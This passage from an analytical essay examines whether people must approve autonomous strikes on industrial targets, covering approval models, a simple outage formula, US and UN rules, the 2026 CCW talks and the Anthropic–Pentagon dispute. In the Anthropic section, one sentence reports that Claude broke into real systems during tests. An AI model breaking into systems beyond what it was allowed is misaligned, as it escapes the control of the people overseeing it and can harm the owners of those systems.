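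Armed forces already send some decisions up the chain of command because of the expected harm to civilians. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed permission from Washington for strikes they expected to kill more than about 30 civilians. Armed forces could use a similar rule for the risk of escalation. An officer could approve a strike on an ordinary fuel depot, for example, while a minister would have to approve the first attack on a power grid or on any network that might serve nuclear forces.

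Finally, human approval lets a government honestly say that it chose to spare the targets it did not hit. But the opponent can't check this, so it is the weakest of the four arguments.

### The case against requiring it

The best argument against requiring approval is that some attacks come too fast for people to approve each shot. A ship's crew may have less than a minute to stop a group of incoming missiles. Many supporters of human control accept automatic defence in such cases. An incoming missile has no civilians aboard, and shooting it down rarely widens a war. The Patriot accidents of 2003 show that even this narrow task can go wrong, but they don't justify manual control against a mass attack.

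If jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator, a rule that the operator must approve the strike during the last minutes of flight would make the drone useless. But an operator can choose a refinery before launch and let software guide the drone to it, as Ukraine and Russia already do with some targets. Jamming is therefore a good reason to automate guidance but a weak reason to let software choose targets.

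Military planners also worry that an opponent will drop the requirement for human approval first. If one side's software could attack in seconds while the other side waited for a person to approve each strike, the slower side might lose. Speed can decide whether air defences stop a missile, but it matters much less in a campaign against steelworks, so the argument is weaker there. A government that copies a careless opponent also accepts the same risk of accidents.

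Some governments go further and argue that machines could make fewer mistakes than people. According to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia told other states in September 2026 that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm that war causes. A machine doesn't panic or get tired, and software might have recognised the school in Minab. But software can help prevent mistakes without the power to order attacks. An army could let it block any strike on a building with a playground and still require a person to approve the rest, so that each might catch the other's errors.

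The last objection to human approval is that review becomes a formality, and experiments and accidents show that this happens. A rule requiring only a signature achieves little, and the signature may be worse than none if it convinces leaders that someone has checked. Armies could fix much of this by giving reviewers more time, independent information and fewer proposals. Removing the reviewers would be easier than making these changes, but it would also remove the people who do catch mistakes.

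### Targets that do not move

A missile launcher may leave its tunnel for only ten minutes, so a fifteen-minute review would give it time to escape. But an attacker can study a refinery for weeks before striking it.

The repair model used earlier for bombed plants gives a rough idea of what approval costs. Suppose a plant runs for R months between shutdowns, each shutdown lasts τ months, and the attacker spends an extra d months getting each new attack approved. The share of time the plant spends offline is

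τ / (R + d + τ)

If R is 2 and τ is 1, the plant is offline 33.3% of the time when approval causes no delay. A one-day delay before each attack lowers this to 33.0%, and a week's delay to about 31%. In a campaign as intense as the one against the German fuel plant at Leuna, with R at about 0.1, a one-day delay would lower the offline time from 91% to 88%. These figures overstate the effect of approval, because officers can review the next attack while the plant is under repair, in which case d is zero.

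Speed is therefore a poor reason to let software choose industrial targets, although three complications make advance approval less simple than it sounds.

A person needs to approve each repeat strike on a site because the circumstances may have changed since the last one. The law of war requires an attack to offer a military advantage in the circumstances at the time, and a second attack may gain less than the first if the plant is already out of action. It may also kill repair crews or firefighters who were not there before. There is usually time for this approval because repairs take days or weeks.

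Civilians may also start using a site after someone has approved it. If each of 200 approved sites has a 1% chance per week of changing to civilian use, about 23 will have changed after 12 weeks (200 × (1 − 0.99¹²)). If each approval expires after two weeks and reviewers catch every change when they renew the list, no more than about 4 will be out of date at any time. The 1% figure is invented, but an expiry date would help at any plausible rate. Checking recent images just before launch would help more.

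The hardest problem is losing contact with a drone in flight. The attacker must cancel a strike on discovering that the target is not military, and leaders may want to cancel one because they have just agreed a truce, but neither is possible if the drone no longer receives messages. Its designers could make it turn back whenever it loses contact, but then the opponent could protect every refinery with a jammer. If the drone carries on instead, whoever launches it must accept that the decision is final several hours before impact. That may be reasonable for an isolated fuel depot, but hitting a power station during ceasefire talks could wreck the talks.

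A person can approve each strike, a list of sites, or attacks within an area over a set period:

| What a person approves | What the person can judge | What is left to software | Main weakness in attacks on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each strike | The site's current use, the likely harm and the political situation | Guidance to the target | Hurried reviewers may approve nearly everything |
| A list of sites | Each site's use on the day of approval | The order and timing of attacks | Entries go out of date |
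| An area and a period | Which kinds of site to attack, and how many | Which sites to attack, and when | Nobody has looked at the particular site |

Approving an area and a period makes sense for hunting mobile launchers, because nobody knows where they will be, but it is much harder to justify for factories, whose locations are usually known. This kind of approval also makes the pace of a campaign harder to control. An officer who authorises attacks on fuel storage in one province for ten days may expect four strikes a night, but the software might hit all forty sites on the first night. The opponent would then see a sudden escalation that nobody had chosen. For industry, the most sensible arrangement is a list of individually approved sites with expiry dates, plus a new decision before each repeat strike.

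### What the existing rules require

No rule now in force requires a person to approve each strike. These are the main texts:

| Text | Key wording | Who has accepted it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | The US Department of Defense | In force when the White House ordered an update in June 2026 |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | "a responsible human chain of command and control" | Sixty countries | Not legally binding |
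| US–China statement (November 2024) | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Presidents Biden and Xi | A political commitment |
| UN decision (November 2026) | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | The states at the review conference | Talks planned for 2027 and 2028 |

The word "appropriate" gives the Pentagon a lot of freedom. In 2018 the United States told other governments that the word referred to human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which is broader than manual control of it. An officer who approves an area and a time period for attacks could meet that standard. The directive does require weapons to finish their attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and to stop or ask for instructions if they can't. Senior officials must also review most autonomous weapons before development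 and again before use, though some supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks are exempt.

The US government had not published a new version of the directive by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report from China's state news agency Xinhua. Just Security argued in July that the definitions needed an update rather than an overhaul. The Pentagon has moved faster on organisation. Vincent reports that it issued a memo setting deadlines for the new Autonomous Warfare Command exactly two months after Hegseth proposed it.

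The Political Declaration began as an American initiative. Its signatories agree to train the people who use or approve military AI, to guard against automation bias, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. An early version also included a provision for states to keep human control over nuclear decisions, but the final version did not. China and Russia have not endorsed it.

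China accepted human control over nuclear weapons in its 2024 statement with the United States. Horowitz notes that Britain and France have made similar commitments. None of these commitments covers conventional strikes, not even those on a communications hub that also carries nuclear orders. A person would still decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, but could be responding to a strike that no person had approved.

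### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

The December 2025 draft by the expert group (GGE on LAWS) would have been quite demanding for a campaign against industry. It covered weapons that damage objects as well as those that kill people, and a weapon still counted as autonomous if a person had set the kinds of target in advance. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a system can carry out by itself, and prevent it from significantly changing its mission without human intervention. An officer could still have approved an area and a period, but only with strict limits.

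In August 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, appealed for binding rules. They warned that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line" by letting machines target people, according to The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners have also focused on weapons aimed at people. A ban limited to such weapons might not cover an attack on an object such as a refinery, even if the attack killed the workers there.

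The expert group held the final session of its three-year mandate in early September. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it, and particularly to keep its paragraph on the human role. On the final day, American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards removed. According to Tan's report, which summarises a Washington Post investigation, these required that weapons work predictably and reliably, that states consider ethics, and that people review targets identified by AI before a strike. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) also reports that the review requirement was removed. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers to a closed session, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

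For AI-run campaigns, the requirement to review targets was probably the most important of these. The chair told states the following week that the final report still called for human judgement and control, but a government could claim to meet that general principle by having an officer switch on the system. Delegations also disagreed over whether another passage should use "shall" or "should". According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations.

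All the states accepted the report on September 4 but disagreed about what it meant. Turkey recorded its own interpretation of the text before joining the consensus, according to another United Nations transcript. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control.

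The review conference in November had to decide what to do next about autonomous weapons. Halfway through, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number of countries in favour at 98, but Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that this includes some that were only open to negotiating an instrument. A clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

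Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the proposal became weaker. By two in the morning on the last night, the "protocol" had become an "instrument", which might or might not be binding. Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by half past three. Løvold clearly favours a treaty, but Jurist also reports that the conference gave the expert group two years to draft a text and put off deciding whether it would be binding.

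The Swiss president of the conference called the agreement to hold more talks a "significant step forward". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that efforts to set rules had stalled, and the ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to start treaty negotiations. The president's claim is hard to accept because, although states have a new schedule, any of them can still block a binding rule in 2028, and the text they will start from is weaker than the draft of a year earlier.

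Løvold concludes that supporters will have to seek a treaty elsewhere. They have done this before, with the bans on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both, and they are among the countries most able to run an AI campaign against industry. A new treaty might still influence their allies and the companies that supply them.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

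In the United States, the argument over human approval also became a contract dispute. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for all lawful purposes, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to agree. Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth said he would label the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously associated with foreign adversaries. The air war on Iran began the next morning, and American forces used Claude in it.

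Anthropic's main objection to fully autonomous weapons was reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that they might one day be critical to national defence but that current AI models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. The company accepted partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, and its terms allowed officers to use Claude to help choose targets as long as people made the decisions.

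The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement, but that it would not let any company dictate the terms of its operational decisions. One reason to leave these decisions to the government is that voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon, but not a supplier's chief executive. Another is that commanders need to know that a tool will work in an emergency. According to The Washington Post, a Pentagon official claimed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, when asked about a nuclear missile heading for the United States, had suggested that the military could call Anthropic to work it out. Anthropic called this account false and said it had agreed to let the Pentagon use Claude for missile defence.

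Anthropic's argument about reliability was sound, and its later reports of Claude breaking into real systems during tests support its caution. The Pentagon was right that a private contract is a poor way to set national policy on the use of force. But it offered instead its own policy, which it can change without a vote in Congress. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline. The terms OpenAI published bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. If the new version of Directive 3000.09 requires less human control, those terms might also restrict the models less.

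A federal judge in California blocked the measures against Anthropic in March while its lawsuit went ahead, but an appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend a related designation. The Pentagon kept replacing Claude. The dispute would have made little difference to the strike on Minab, because Anthropic's terms allowed AI to help with targeting when a person gave the order.

### Agreements to limit accidents

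Some proposals aim to stop accidents from escalating without banning any weapon. Horowitz suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on a 1972 deal between the United States and the Soviet Union to prevent dangerous encounters at sea. Countries would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy and meet regularly to discuss incidents. If a drone then strayed across a border and hit a pipeline, the victim would have some reason to believe it was an accident.

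Horowitz expects only modest benefits from such an agreement. He thinks the 1972 agreement only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. An agreement on autonomous systems would work best in peacetime, and governments would worry about revealing what their weapons can do or helping a rival fix its own. Two countries already bombing each other's factories are unlikely to exchange such information. The agreement could be more useful between one of them and a nearby nuclear power, such as between Russia and a NATO member whose airspace Russian drones have entered.

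He also suggests that countries pledge to keep people in control of nuclear launches, but those most tempted to automate their response would be the least willing to sign.

It is difficult to check compliance with a rule requiring human approval. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors had to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked the same from outside, which they did by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that there is no equivalent measurement for AI. A software change can let a drone that previously waited for approval attack without it. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models can't yet provide evidence that all experts would accept.

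Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in 2013. A military would keep a sealed record of each attack, including who authorised it, and deposit a digital fingerprint of the record at the time of the attack. If someone later questioned the attack, investigators could open the record and use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had altered it. The record could show that an officer had approved a strike on a refinery, but not whether the officer had considered it for ten minutes or two seconds. A military could also create a false record before the attack.

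Promises about what a country attacks are much easier to check than promises about how it decides to attack. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of these facilities every January since 1992. If a listed site blew up, both governments would know. Other rivals could exchange lists of reactors, dams and early-warning radars for each side's targeting software to avoid, though they would probably leave out any communications hub that secretly carries nuclear orders.
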